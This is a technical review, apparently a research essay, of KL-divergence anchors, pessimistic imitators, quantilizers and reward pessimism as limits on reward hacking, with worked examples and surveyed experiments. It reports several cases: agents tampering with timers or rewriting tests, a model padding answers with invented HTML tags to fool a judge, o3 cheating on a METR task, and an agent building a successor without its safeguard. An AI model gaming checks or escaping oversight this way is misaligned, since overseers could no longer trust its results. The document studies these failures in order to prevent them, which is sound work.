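A further theorem gives an upper bound on the probability of bad events that the human would cause only rarely, when the imitator acts alone. However, the bound falls only with the cube of a logarithm. Over 1,000 steps, even with the most favourable constants, it exceeds one unless the human would cause the event less than about once in 10¹⁴³ histories. The bound is zero for events the human would never cause.

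### The costs

Nobody can run the imitator if it considers all computable hypotheses. Restricting it to programs that run in linear time makes it computable in principle, but still far too slow to use. Designers must also estimate w to set α, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda have no general method for this. Their proof requires some hypothesis to match the human exactly, and they say that in many settings none will. They expect that a close match would often be good enough, but they do not prove it.

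The anchored agent may also be unable to act. In the example with α = 0.05, the imitator's action probabilities add up to 0.8, so an agent that always acts without asking uses at least log(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats, per decision. A ten-nat budget covers about 45 such decisions, or about 11 at α = 0.005. If every action has zero probability, no finite budget allows the agent to act. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the agent decline to choose, ideally handing the decision to a human, and suggest giving interrupted sequences zero utility so that the agent acts when it can. Deferring to a human is more practical for a coding agent that can wait overnight for an answer than for a vehicle in traffic.

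Any agent that starts out ignorant and must avoid certain mistakes seems to need some help from a human. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that in general an algorithm must either keep asking a mentor or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an ordinary learning algorithm can learn, the rate of asking and the regret (the shortfall compared with the mentor) can both approach zero.

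*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that must also earn a high reward. Its agent asks for help when the current state is far from any it has already seen, so it needs no Bayesian weights. This method assumes that what is right in one state is nearly right in similar ones. The total regret grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) over T steps, where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Ignoring constants, the average regret over a million steps is 0.03 per step with one dimension and 0.53 with ten. The agent eventually becomes self-sufficient, but in a complicated world the guaranteed average regret falls very slowly.

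### Ensembles as a stand-in

The obvious approximation is to train several imitators and take the lowest probability that any of them gives each action. Cohen and colleagues think this may be a step in the right direction, but they hesitate to endorse it where catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that the imitators cover all the relevant hypotheses.

A case where the engineers would never tamper illustrates their worry. Five networks trained on the same records might each give tampering a probability of one in a thousand, because nothing in the records rules it out. The lowest of the five probabilities is then still one in a thousand, so always tampering uses only 6.9 nats. The theorem requires that, for every action, at least one member gives a probability no higher than the human's, and disagreement among the members does not guarantee this.

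Too much disagreement within the ensemble is also a problem. If the ensemble leaves 2% of the probability unassigned at every token, the agent has about a 0.6% chance of writing 256 tokens without asking for help.

The working method most similar to the pessimistic imitator combines generative models. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) draw a candidate answer from a randomly chosen model. They accept it with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average over all the models. If they reject it, they try again, and the system abstains after R failed rounds. With s = 1 and R = 1, this produces each answer with exactly the lowest probability any model gives it, which is the pessimistic imitator's rule applied to whole answers. For any set of unsafe answers, the system's risk is at most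 R times the average risk of the s safest models, even if nobody knows which models those are.

The test of the method used 30 image prompts and three sources, one of which hid a credit card number in its images. Picking a source at random would leak the number a third of the time.

| Rounds allowed (R) | Abstained | Returned an image with the hidden number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 0% |
| 2 | 23% | 0% |
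| 3 | 10% | 0% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% |

These zeros come from only 30 prompts, so the true leak rate could be as high as 12%. The two honest sources were also the same image model, so they agreed perfectly. Kalai and colleagues warn that separately trained language models may overlap very little, and that the overlap may shrink exponentially with answer length. Their guarantee also compares the system with its safest members, so it does not protect against an error that all the imitators share.

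*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes a method for reducing abstention. After the last round, the method returns one of the better rejected candidates with probability 1/2. But an imitator built this way could give an action more probability than the human does, so the proof above would no longer apply.

### Pessimism about the reward

Another remedy applies the same caution to the utility function. The agent considers many hypotheses about what people want and scores each action near the low end of what those hypotheses say it is worth. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a formula for this. They imagine an adversary who may make the beliefs about an action's utility gloomier, at a price of β per nat of change. The agent should then replace U(a) with

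−β × log E[ exp(−U(a)/β) ]

where the average runs over the plausible values of U(a). A very large β gives the plain average and a very small one gives the lowest plausible value. If the values follow a normal distribution, the formula reduces to the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. They use the same β as the KL penalty, although the two could differ.

Suppose five reward models score the coding agent's options. They all give honest work the same score, but four give tampering a utility of 10 and one gives it 0. At β = 1 the formula gives tampering a utility of 1.6, and the anchored agent tampers about 0.016% of the time, compared with 40.9% when it uses a score of 10. The single score of 0 almost entirely determines this result. If all five models give tampering a 10, their scores show no uncertainty and the agent tampers 40.9% of the time.

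Reward pessimism assumes that the reward models are uncertain wherever they are wrong. Models that count a trader's profits and ignore market crashes would all give a profitable crash a high reward. A pessimistic imitator could still block the crash if traders never cause one deliberately, even without a model of why crashes are bad. However, it would also block a harmless new strategy that no trader would use but a pessimistic reward model might accept.

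Estimating the uncertainty is itself hard. Hahami and colleagues calculate that an ensemble of five models estimates the variance with a typical error of about 71%. *RewardUQ* (2026) notes that adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores does not affect how well it predicts human choices, so models can seem to disagree when they differ only by a constant. Its training method corrects for this and keeps each model near its own random starting point so that the models stay diverse.

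Reward pessimism has the better experimental record because people can already build it. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a reward model to give the answers an optimiser would pick low scores relative to a reference policy's answers, while still predicting recorded human preferences. They then trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarise posts. The table gives the share of its summaries that a larger model preferred to human-written ones, with the KL divergence from the reference policy in brackets.

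| Reward model | With a KL penalty | Without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

Without an anchor, the ordinary reward model led to disaster, while the pessimistic one did not. But the best result with pessimism was only slightly better than the best with an ordinary anchor, and it came from an agent about twelve times as far from the reference policy. If the pessimistic reward model overrates some bad behaviour, nothing else restrains that agent. The theorem supporting pessimism assumes that the model can represent the true reward and that the data cover good policies. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative training beforehand can make later reward hacking worse.

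Too much caution can prevent an agent from achieving its goal. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divided each action's estimated value by a number that grows with disagreement among value estimates and among simulated human raters. In a small grid world with three tempting traps, trap visits fell by 93.6%, from 4,289.5 to 274, but average reward fell from 166 to 1.2. Much of the lost reward had come from the traps, but reaching the goal was worth 10, so the agent probably seldom got there. The method assumes that reward errors grow with measured uncertainty, as Singha acknowledges. This assumption is easier to satisfy with simulated raters than with real people who share a mistake.

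Designers can also use the reward to favour typical behaviour. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) draws several answers from a model and picks the one with the highest score after subtracting an uncertainty estimate. The estimate is meant to be small for answers typical of the model and large for unusual ones, so the method acts partly as an anchor. It also has an anchor's weakness, since an answer may be typical of a learned model even though no human would give it.

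Ebtekar and Cohen designed an agent that combines pessimism about reward with asking for help. It allows for a terrible reward of −L and hands control to a mentor when its expected utility falls. They prove that its average regret against its best mentor approaches zero, and that the expected number of handovers for safety has a finite limit proportional to L. If the agent looks about 100 steps ahead, its true environment takes 100 bits to describe, and L is 1,000, the limit is 6.9 million. Each extra bit in the description of the events it must avoid doubles both L and the limit.

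The agent also hands control to its mentors at random, so that it can learn from them. Under the paper's schedule, with the same 100-step outlook, mentors would still act about 70% of the time after a million steps and about a quarter of the time after a billion.

Unlike an anchored agent, this one optimises freely in familiar situations. Its guarantee covers only things the mentors have not yet done, and weakens with each repetition. If a mentor occasionally tampers with a timer, the agent may eventually do so every time, whereas anchoring it to the human would keep tampering rare. Ebtekar and Cohen also point out that the agent might build a successor without the safeguard, and a mentor who then took control of the original might be unable to stop the successor.

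## Why some developers weaken or drop the anchor

While Cohen and colleagues were proposing a more cautious anchor, many developers of language models were weakening or removing theirs for practical reasons. When a program can check whether an answer is right, a model has fewer ways to get a high reward for a bad answer, and an anchor may do little except slow its learning.

### Two uses of a KL penalty

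Besides serving as a safety limit, a KL penalty can keep training steady, because a model that changes too much in one update can lose abilities it already had.

Both uses are older than ChatGPT. Cohen and colleagues list penalties for moving away from a base policy going back to 2017, including those in OpenAI's work on summarising posts and following instructions. *FG-ExPO* (2026), a paper on adjusting the penalty during training, mentions Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017. PPO's penalty compares the model with a recent version of itself, so it limits how fast the model changes but not how far it ends up from the original.

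Training from human feedback usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which many developers now use for mathematics and code. GRPO draws a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. It puts the penalty in the loss, the quantity that training minimises, instead of in the reward. This keeps the comparison between answers simple. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers also use the penalty when a checker replaces the reward model.

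When developers move the divergence penalty from the reward to the loss, they usually implement it so that it counts each token's divergence separately. As a side effect, the penalty no longer discourages an early token that leads to large divergence later in the answer.

### Over-optimisation curves

The best-known evidence for a safety limit comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. They used one reward function as a stand-in for true utility and a simpler one as the proxy. Both functions gave nearly the same scores to the base policy's behaviour. Gao and his colleagues then optimised the proxy and plotted the true score against distance from the base policy, measured as the square root of the KL divergence.

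Cohen and colleagues summarise the result as the true score roughly following an upside-down parabola as the agent moves away from the base policy. If the parabola were exact, the whole gain would be gone at twice the peak's distance from the base policy, or four times its KL divergence. For example, if the peak came at 9 nats, an agent at 36 nats would be no better than the base policy. Cohen and colleagues think their theory about learned base policies helps explain why the true score can be low at only moderate divergence.

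The curves support stopping at some distance from the anchor, but they do not show that a KL penalty is the best way to do it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) cites the same study for the point that a penalty slows training and may not improve the result. If the penalty only slows the agent's movement along the same curve, developers could get the same effect by ending training sooner.

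Their own experiments suggest that there is no single curve. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using a large reward model to supply both the simulated human preferences and the true score. In some runs they periodically replaced the penalty's reference model (the base policy it compares against) with the current model. With these resets, a one-billion-parameter model reached a higher true score than with a fixed penalty of any strength they tried. Its summaries beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time, compared with 62.2% under a tuned fixed penalty. Resets did not help the best of the four models, which scored 82.0% with them and 82.5% without.

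In theory, ten resets lead to the same optimal policy as a single run with a tenth of the penalty. However, weakening the penalty directly did not reproduce the gain from resets, so the result depends on how training proceeds as well as how far the model moves. Resets help with training but are a poor safety limit, because each one lets the model drift further from the original.

*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026), a paper on image generation, reports that a weaker penalty for diverging from the initial model made training faster, while a stronger one typically gave better-looking images. Large, unstable divergence usually occurred alongside severe reward hacking.

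### What developers now report

In 2024 Cohen and colleagues wrote that all cutting-edge language models had a KL anchor to a purely predictive base policy. Developers who publish their methods have since divided on whether to keep it. Five reports show the range of approaches. *GLM-4.5* (2025) and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describe large Chinese open-weight models, *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a fully open American one, and *Aryabhata 2* (2026) and *Euston* (2026) describe smaller models for science and mathematics. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, covers several more.

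| Model or project | KL penalty in reinforcement learning | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| *GLM-4.5* | None in reasoning training | None |
| *Olmo 3* | None | Allows larger updates; no over-optimisation or instability without it |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Varies by subject; weak or absent in some, such as mathematics | Better performance |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | None | The penalty restricted growth in answer length |
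| Skywork-OR1 | None | The penalty held the model too close to the reference |
| *Aryabhata 2* | None | Too little memory for a second model |
| *Euston* | Very weak (0.001) | Freedom to move away from the reference |
| Kimi | Kept | Training stability, according to Ackermann and colleagues |
| Light-R1, Logic-RL | Kept | None in the survey, which reports substantial improvements |

*GLM-4.5* does not explain why it omits the KL term, but the same passage stresses that the reward is precise when a program can check the answer. The paper's formula for training web-search and coding agents has no KL term either.

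The Olmo developers dropped the penalty when training on less precise rewards too. About a fifth of the prompts for their reasoning model were general chat, where another language model judged the answers. But they did use an anchor before reinforcement learning, when they trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and its formula includes a pull towards a reference model.

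A very weak penalty may have little more effect than none. The reward in *Euston* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If a model always gives an answer that the reference model would give once in a billion tries, this adds 20.7 nats of divergence. At a penalty strength of 0.001, that takes only about 0.02 off the reward, which would hardly discourage a hack that earns the full point.

These reports do not cover OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so they do not establish how many of the strongest models still have an anchor. But they show that the 2024 statement no longer describes the field as a whole. They also show that developers based most of their decisions on performance, stability and memory, and that few discussed the penalty as protection against rare, serious harm.

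### How a penalty holds back learning

Skywork-OR1's developers tested the penalty on a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* reports that the penalty quickly pulled the model's divergence towards zero, and that the model's score on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination then levelled off.

Long answers make the conflict worse. *Olmo 3* reports an average length of 14,628 tokens for answers written during training. Cohen and colleagues spread a budget of ten nats over 256 tokens. The same budget spread over 14,628 tokens would allow about 0.0007 nats per token. A model learning a new way to reason will probably need much more.

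An anchor also preserves the base policy's faults. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, describe a model that answers a political question with a left-leaning reply 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the left-leaning reply at 1 and the neutral one at 2. With β = 1, the optimal anchored model still gives the left-leaning reply 77% of the time. If the designers exaggerate the user's preference by scoring the replies 0 and 3, the model gives the neutral reply 69% of the time. With only two replies, this has the same effect as cutting β to a third, because the result depends only on the reward gap divided by β. Exaggerating the preference is therefore partly a way of weakening the anchor, although the full method sets the exaggeration separately for each prompt and limits its size.

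Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, found a less obvious drawback. They had a network of 101,706 parameters answer 64 single-digit multiplication questions by choosing among the 100 two-digit answers, a task small enough for them to calculate every probability. For each question, the checker accepted the right answer and one particular wrong answer, which served as a built-in hack. Before reinforcement learning, the network was right 44% of the time, and on average about 13% of its accepted answers were wrong.

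In theory, anchoring leaves that 13% unchanged. The right answer and the accepted wrong one earn the same reward, so the optimal policy keeps the odds between them the same. If their initial probabilities are 40% and 10%, the odds stay at four to one for every β. Weakening the anchor makes both answers more common and rejected answers less common, but it doesn't change the wrong answer's share of accepted answers.

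Actual training differed from this prediction because the questions shared one set of parameters. When only one question in 64 accepted a given wrong answer, training on the other 63 made that answer less likely on every question. The network mostly stopped using the hack, even where it would have earned the reward. The share of accepted answers that were wrong fell from about 13% to 2.5%, and accuracy reached 97.8%. Raising the KL penalty to 0.3 returned that share to about 13% and cut accuracy to 82.1%. Most of the loss comes from the accepted wrong answers, which limit accuracy to about 87%. The rest comes from rejected answers, which the network still sometimes gives when the penalty is this strong.

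When every question accepted the same wrong answer, however, nothing pushed that answer down, and its share of accepted answers rose by 66 percentage points under GRPO. In theory, a strong enough anchor would have held the share at 13%.

This experiment tests whether the anchor limits hacking, although the only harm is a wrong product. Li and colleagues conclude that a penalty helps only if the base policy's mix of accepted answers is better than the mix training would otherwise reach. They had planted the wrong answers in the network's earlier training, so it did not have to discover a hack. The benefit also depended on the learning rate. At the two highest rates, the network hacked more even when only one question accepted the wrong answer.

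### Protecting the reward in other ways

Ackermann and colleagues argue that developers should keep a model where its reward is accurate, which need not be close to the base policy. They expect many reward errors to form sharp peaks, where a small change to an answer, such as odd formatting, raises the score sharply. Their method, gradient regularization, penalises the squared size of the training gradient, which measures how steeply the score changes as the model's parameters change. This favours flat regions, where a high score does not depend on fine details. The method made each update slower, but in one set-up the increase was from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

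They compared the methods on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. In some runs a simple rule checked the answer and its format, and in others a small language model that was given the correct solution judged the answer. The table gives the true accuracy after training.

| Method | Rule, 0.5 billion parameters | Rule, 1.5 billion | Judge, 0.5 billion | Judge, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
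| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

When the rule scored the answers, there was little to hack, so that comparison mainly tests whether the KL penalty helps training. The penalty lowered the smaller model's score by eight points and did not help the larger model. It did protect against hacking when the judge scored the answers. Without the penalty, the smaller model learned to raise its score with surplus brackets and invented HTML tags, and the larger model lost almost all its real ability. Gradient regularization protected both models better than the KL penalty did.

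Gradient regularization also did better than a KL penalty in training from preferences. Before training, a judge preferred a three-billion-parameter model's answers to reference answers 26.3% of the time. After training, that share was 44.2% with no penalty, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 59.2% with gradient regularization. These are good results for small models. The supporting theory is less secure because it assumes continuous actions, whereas language models choose discrete tokens.

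Training can go wrong even when the model cannot cheat the rule that assigns its reward. On a harder set of mathematics problems, the unregularized model kept improving on the easiest fifth of questions after the first 250 steps but got worse on the hardest fifth, falling from 15.2% to 14.3%. With gradient regularization, accuracy on the hardest fifth rose from 15.4% to 16.2%. These changes are small, but they suggest that training can favour easy reward at the expense of difficult problems.

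Developers can also repair the checker. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of wrongly accepted answers. One removed a single wrong answer that the checker accepted for every question, and the other removed wrong answers that differed from question to question. Accuracy was 0.987 after removing the shared error and 0.909 after removing the scattered ones, and the gap grew to 38 points at a higher learning rate. The checker's score stayed above 0.97 in both cases, so the developers could not have seen the difference by watching the reward.

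Another approach is to combine several kinds of check. The *GLM-4.5* team used fixed rules, a reward model and a model that writes critiques for training on instructions. They saw no clear evidence of reward hacking in roughly 1,000 training steps, and a separate benchmark score rose along with the reward over those steps.

### Where the penalty still helps training

Some developers who remove the KL penalty find that training fails. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO collapsed without the penalty when the reward was rare and came only at the end of a task, and that errors increased as training went on. The penalty in these experiments compared the model with the recent version that had generated its training data. The result is therefore evidence that the penalty helps training, but it leaves open whether a fixed anchor makes a model safe.

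*GUI-Libra* (2026), which studies agents that operate computer interfaces, is more relevant to safety. Removing the penalty made the agent's choices much less varied, a sign that it was overfitting. Scores on recorded steps predicted success on live tasks significantly better for agents trained with a penalty than for those trained without one. A developer who cannot test an agent on every live task needs those scores to be predictive. But the experiments measured task success, and an agent can succeed at a task while causing harm elsewhere.

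*FG-ExPO* keeps the penalty but loosens it when the model fails most of a batch of questions and tightens it when the model succeeds. Together with a change in how training selects questions, this raised an eight-billion-parameter model's average score on competition problems by 2.66 points, counting a problem as solved if any of 32 attempts was right. As a safety limit, the rule is arguably backwards, because the anchor is loosest on problems the model cannot solve honestly, where it gains most from cheating.

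### Whether early caution backfires

*Pessimism's Paradox* argues that a tight anchor early in training can increase reward hacking later. Subramanyam Sahoo and colleagues first trained a 14-billion-parameter model with DPO at three levels of conservatism. They then trained each version further against three small reward models and compared the reward with true accuracy on GSM8K. They measured the damage by adding up how far the reward outgrew the accuracy. The total was 31.1 for the least conservative version, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the most conservative.

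This does address a safety question, but the evidence is weak. Three values would fall in increasing order by chance one time in six. The later training also used a KL penalty that grew with the level of conservatism, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the earlier stage. The proposed explanation is that conservative training narrows the range of a model's answers, but the measured variety was nearly identical in all three versions. The accompanying proof shows that variety rises with conservatism, which contradicts the proposition it is meant to support.

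The damage measure divides each score by its starting value, so it becomes unreliable when a starting value is close to zero. In the least conservative run, the gap between the two scaled scores reached minus three million, which suggests that one of the starting values was almost zero. Since the measure ignores negative gaps, that run's low total is weak evidence of how much hacking occurred.

### The reply from the anchor's defenders

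Defenders of the anchor can accept most of these results. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that anchoring limits what reinforcement learning can achieve, because it gives up the highest-scoring policies to avoid catastrophic ones. On this view, losing a few points in mathematics is acceptable if the anchor prevents something much worse.

They can also point out that a checkable answer does not turn the proxy into the true utility. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, note that a checker for final answers gives the same reward to careful reasoning and to a lucky guess with invented reasoning. The reward in *Euston* depends only on whether the model correctly labels a statement true or false, so a model that guesses would be right about half the time if the labels were balanced. Agents with tools have more ways to cheat, such as rewriting the tests.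 o3 cheated on a METR task even though the scoring program could check the output exactly.

The multiplication experiment gives this worry some support. In that experiment, unanchored training made a wrong answer that was accepted on every question far more common. Disabling a timer or editing a test file is similar because it works on a great many tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that this may explain why earlier studies disagree, though they have not tested the explanation on real language models. In one study they cite, checker errors of up to 20% changed the results by less than a point. In another, reinforcement learning amplified a hack that edited the test file, starting from only a trace of contaminated data. They also cite Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found that models that learned to hack rewards in realistic training went on to misbehave more broadly.

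High scores do not show that an anchor is unnecessary, because average accuracy hardly changes if a model does something disastrous once in 10,000 answers. The experiments with gradient regularization and repaired checkers did not measure such events, and neither method limits them. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method, gradient regularization, could even favour a reward error that is broad and flat. An anchor to trusted behaviour would limit rare harms without anyone having to identify them first.

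Restoring the KL penalty to current recipes would not provide that protection, however. The open models that Golechha and colleagues studied learned to cheat despite a KL penalty. The reference model is also often no longer an imitator of humans. The *Olmo 3* developers began reinforcement learning from a model that had learned to prefer answers written by another AI system, Qwen3 32B. A penalty towards that model would have kept the trained model close to those habits as much as to human ones. To use the penalty as a safety limit, a developer would have to choose the base policy for its conduct and fix a total KL budget in advance, instead of tuning the penalty's weight, β, for the highest score.

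## What a small divergence allows when rare errors are large

Even with a trusted base policy and a fixed budget, an anchor's protection depends on which divergence the budget limits. The usual divergence measures differ most in how they treat very rare actions, and a flawed proxy may have its largest errors on those actions.

### One rare event under four limits

A quantilizer with q = 1/e (about 0.37) multiplies the probability of every action it keeps by e (about 2.72) and drops the rest. Its KL divergence from the base policy is log e = 1 nat, its chi-squared divergence is e − 1 ≈ 1.72, and its total variation distance, the amount of probability it has moved, is 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63.

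Now suppose the designers allow some other agent exactly one of these amounts, and the agent uses all of it to bring about an event that the base policy causes once in a million times. It gets furthest by multiplying the probability of every way of causing the event by the same factor and shrinking everything else in proportion. If the event has probability p under the base policy and a under the agent, the divergences are

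KL = a × log(a/p) + (1 − a) × log[(1 − a)/(1 − p)]

χ² = (a − p)² / [p × (1 − p)]

total variation = a − p

Solving each for a gives the highest probability the agent can reach. For chi-squared this is about √(1.72 × p), or 0.13%. The KL equation has no simple closed-form solution, but 9.5% satisfies it, since 0.095 × log 95,000 is 1.09 and 0.905 × log 0.905 is −0.09, which sum to 1. The quantilizer's cap on probability ratios gives 2.72 × p. The table repeats the calculation for rarer events.

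| Limit | Base probability one in a million | One in a billion | One in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ratio above 2.72 | 2.7 in a million | 2.7 in a billion | 2.7 in a trillion |
| Chi-squared of 1.72 | 0.13% | 0.0041% | 0.00013% |
| KL of 1 nat | 9.5% | 5.9% | 4.3% |
| Total variation of 0.63 | 63% | 63% | 63% |

If the event becomes a million times rarer among humans, the agent with a KL limit can still cause it almost half as often as before. To hold the one-in-a-million event to 2.7 in a million, the designers would have to tighten the KL limit to about a millionth of a nat, the chi-squared limit to about three millionths, or the total-variation limit to under two millionths. An agent that close to the base policy could hardly improve on it at anything. The quantilizer offers the same protection while moving 63% of the probability.

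These are worst cases, because an agent uses its whole allowance on one event only if the proxy rewards that event enough. If an action scores S more than ordinary behaviour, an agent with a KL penalty multiplies the action's odds by exp(S/β). This offsets a base probability of p once S reaches β × log(1/p). In the coding example, tampering scores 9 more than tidying and log(1/p) is 9.2, so at β = 1 the two nearly balance and the agent tampers about as often as it tidies. At β = 2, tampering would have to score about 18 more for the same result. A KL penalty therefore works as long as the scores of rare actions grow more slowly than log(1/p).

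### Why total variation does worst

Cohen and colleagues show that a total-variation limit makes only proxy-optimal actions more common. To see why, suppose the agent had raised the probability of an action that was not proxy-optimal. It could move a small amount of probability ε from that action to an optimal one. Removing it reduces the distance by ε and adding it increases the distance by at most ε, so the new policy would still be within the limit. The new policy would also score higher, so the old one cannot have been the best available.

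With a limit of 0.1 in the coding example, the agent moves ten percentage points of probability from tidying, the lowest-scoring option, to tampering. It then tampers 10% of the time, however rarely the human demonstrators did, and finds a genuine speed-up no more often than they did.

### Heavy tails

A KL limit can also fail completely, if the proxy has the wrong kind of distribution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study this case. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target.) Let F̄(x) be the chance that behaviour drawn from the base policy scores above x. The score is heavy-tailed if, for every t > 0,

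e^(tx) × F̄(x) → ∞ as x → ∞

so that extreme scores become rarer more slowly than any exponential. Power laws and the lognormal distribution are heavy-tailed. The normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

Their main theorem says that if the proxy is heavy-tailed under the base policy, then for any target M and any ε above zero, some policy has an expected proxy utility above M and a KL divergence below ε. The construction is simple. Choose a threshold t and a constant c, raise the total probability of scoring above t to c/t, and keep the proportions among those outcomes, and among all the others, as they were. Each outcome above the threshold is worth more than t, so together they add at least c to the average. The KL divergence is at most about

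(c/t) × log[1/F̄(t)]

For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the whole expression shrinks to zero as t rises.

Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, so the base policy's average score is 1.5. With c = 100, the numbers are as follows.

| Threshold t | Base policy's chance of exceeding it | Agent's chance | Agent's average proxy utility | KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
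|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 10¹² | 1 in 100 | about 150 | 0.22 | 10⁸ |
| 1 million | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 10,000 | about 150 | 0.003 | 10¹⁰ |
| 100 million | 1 in 10²⁴ | 1 in a million | about 150 | 0.00004 | 10¹² |

The agent in the last row acts abnormally one time in a million, and its KL divergence from the base policy is very small. If the tail were exponential instead, with a chance of e^(−t) that a score exceeds t, any agent that raised the average score by 100 would have to diverge from the base policy by at least 95 nats.

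Kwa and colleagues also prove that the average of a light-tailed quantity can move only slightly when the KL divergence is tiny. So if the true utility is light-tailed and the heavy tail comes from the proxy's errors, the agent's proxy utility can be arbitrarily high while its true utility stays near the base policy's level. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, which is slightly misleading because the agent in this result is just no better than the base policy. But the theorem that allows the high proxy utility applies to any heavy-tailed quantity. If the harm done by rare actions is heavy-tailed, some policy with almost no KL divergence from the base policy has enormous expected harm.

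A further theorem extends the result to language models. The proof works because each token is appended to the text and the score depends only on the finished text. Kwa and colleagues also note that the weakness comes from KL itself, so comparing occupancy measures instead of action probabilities does not remove it.

The theorem shows that bad policies exist within the limit, but it doesn't show that training will find them. With a fixed penalty β, the sum Z in the formula for the best anchored policy is infinite, so there is no best policy, and the outcome depends on how training proceeds. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that proxy utility and divergence will both grow without limit, and that true utility may grow with them. They are more pessimistic about a hard KL budget. They imagine an agent that can adjust the quality of its ordinary work, how often it hacks the reward and how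 severe each hack is. Once the score is large, the agent can raise it most within the budget by making its hacks more severe and letting quality slip.

### Light tails and independent errors

The contrasting theorem is much more encouraging. Write the proxy as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. If both are light-tailed and independent of each other, and V has no upper limit, then expected true utility grows without limit as β falls to zero. Independence does most of the work. The agent multiplies each base probability by exp(U/β), which equals exp(V/β) × exp(X/β), so it selects for true utility exactly as hard as if there were no error. (The theorem strictly needs tails that fall faster than exponentially, because with an exponential tail Z becomes infinite once β is small enough.)

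Some of the divergence still goes into increasing the error. If the true utility V and the error X are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence budget of 10 nats raises V by 3.2, compared with 4.5 for an agent that could optimise V directly.

Kwa and colleagues find a similar division for an agent that picks at random among the base policy's actions scoring above a threshold. This agent is a quantilizer, with q equal to the base policy's probability of scoring above the threshold. If the error is independent of true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the true utility of the chosen actions falls back to the base policy's average as the threshold rises, because a very high score most likely comes from a very large error on an action of ordinary quality. If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential, true utility instead rises without limit. So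 when errors are heavy-tailed, a quantilizer's cap still limits harm, but making q very small brings no benefit.

Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models seem to violate it. They give an example where V is normal with a standard deviation of 1 and the proxy is exactly right except when V lies between −1 and 1, where the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2. All the tails are light and the error averages zero at every value of V. Yet the highest scores come almost entirely from mediocre actions with lucky errors, so true utility stops rising. (They give its limit as 0, but a direct calculation gives 1.)

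The same thing can happen when a reward model picks the best of n answers to a problem. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, suppose that the scores of right and wrong answers are both normally distributed. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy improves at first and then falls towards zero as n grows. Wrong answers catch up at roughly

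n = exp[ (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) ]

Suppose right answers have a mean score of 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers have a mean score of 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. The highest-scoring wrong answer then starts to outscore the highest-scoring right answer at about 3,000 sampled answers. Choosing the highest-scoring of 3,000 answers gives a policy only about 7 nats from the base policy. Scores from real reward models were consistent with the predicted patterns.

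So light tails do not make a KL anchor safe. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured appeared to be light-tailed, yet Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw true scores fall under heavy optimisation. Kwa and colleagues explain this fall by dependence between error and true utility.

### What reward models' tails look like

Those measurements date from 2024 and covered two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia. Kwa and colleagues used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 7B. Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked approximately normal, as did the Pythia-based model's scores for random tokens. One outlier made Starling's scores for random tokens ambiguous.

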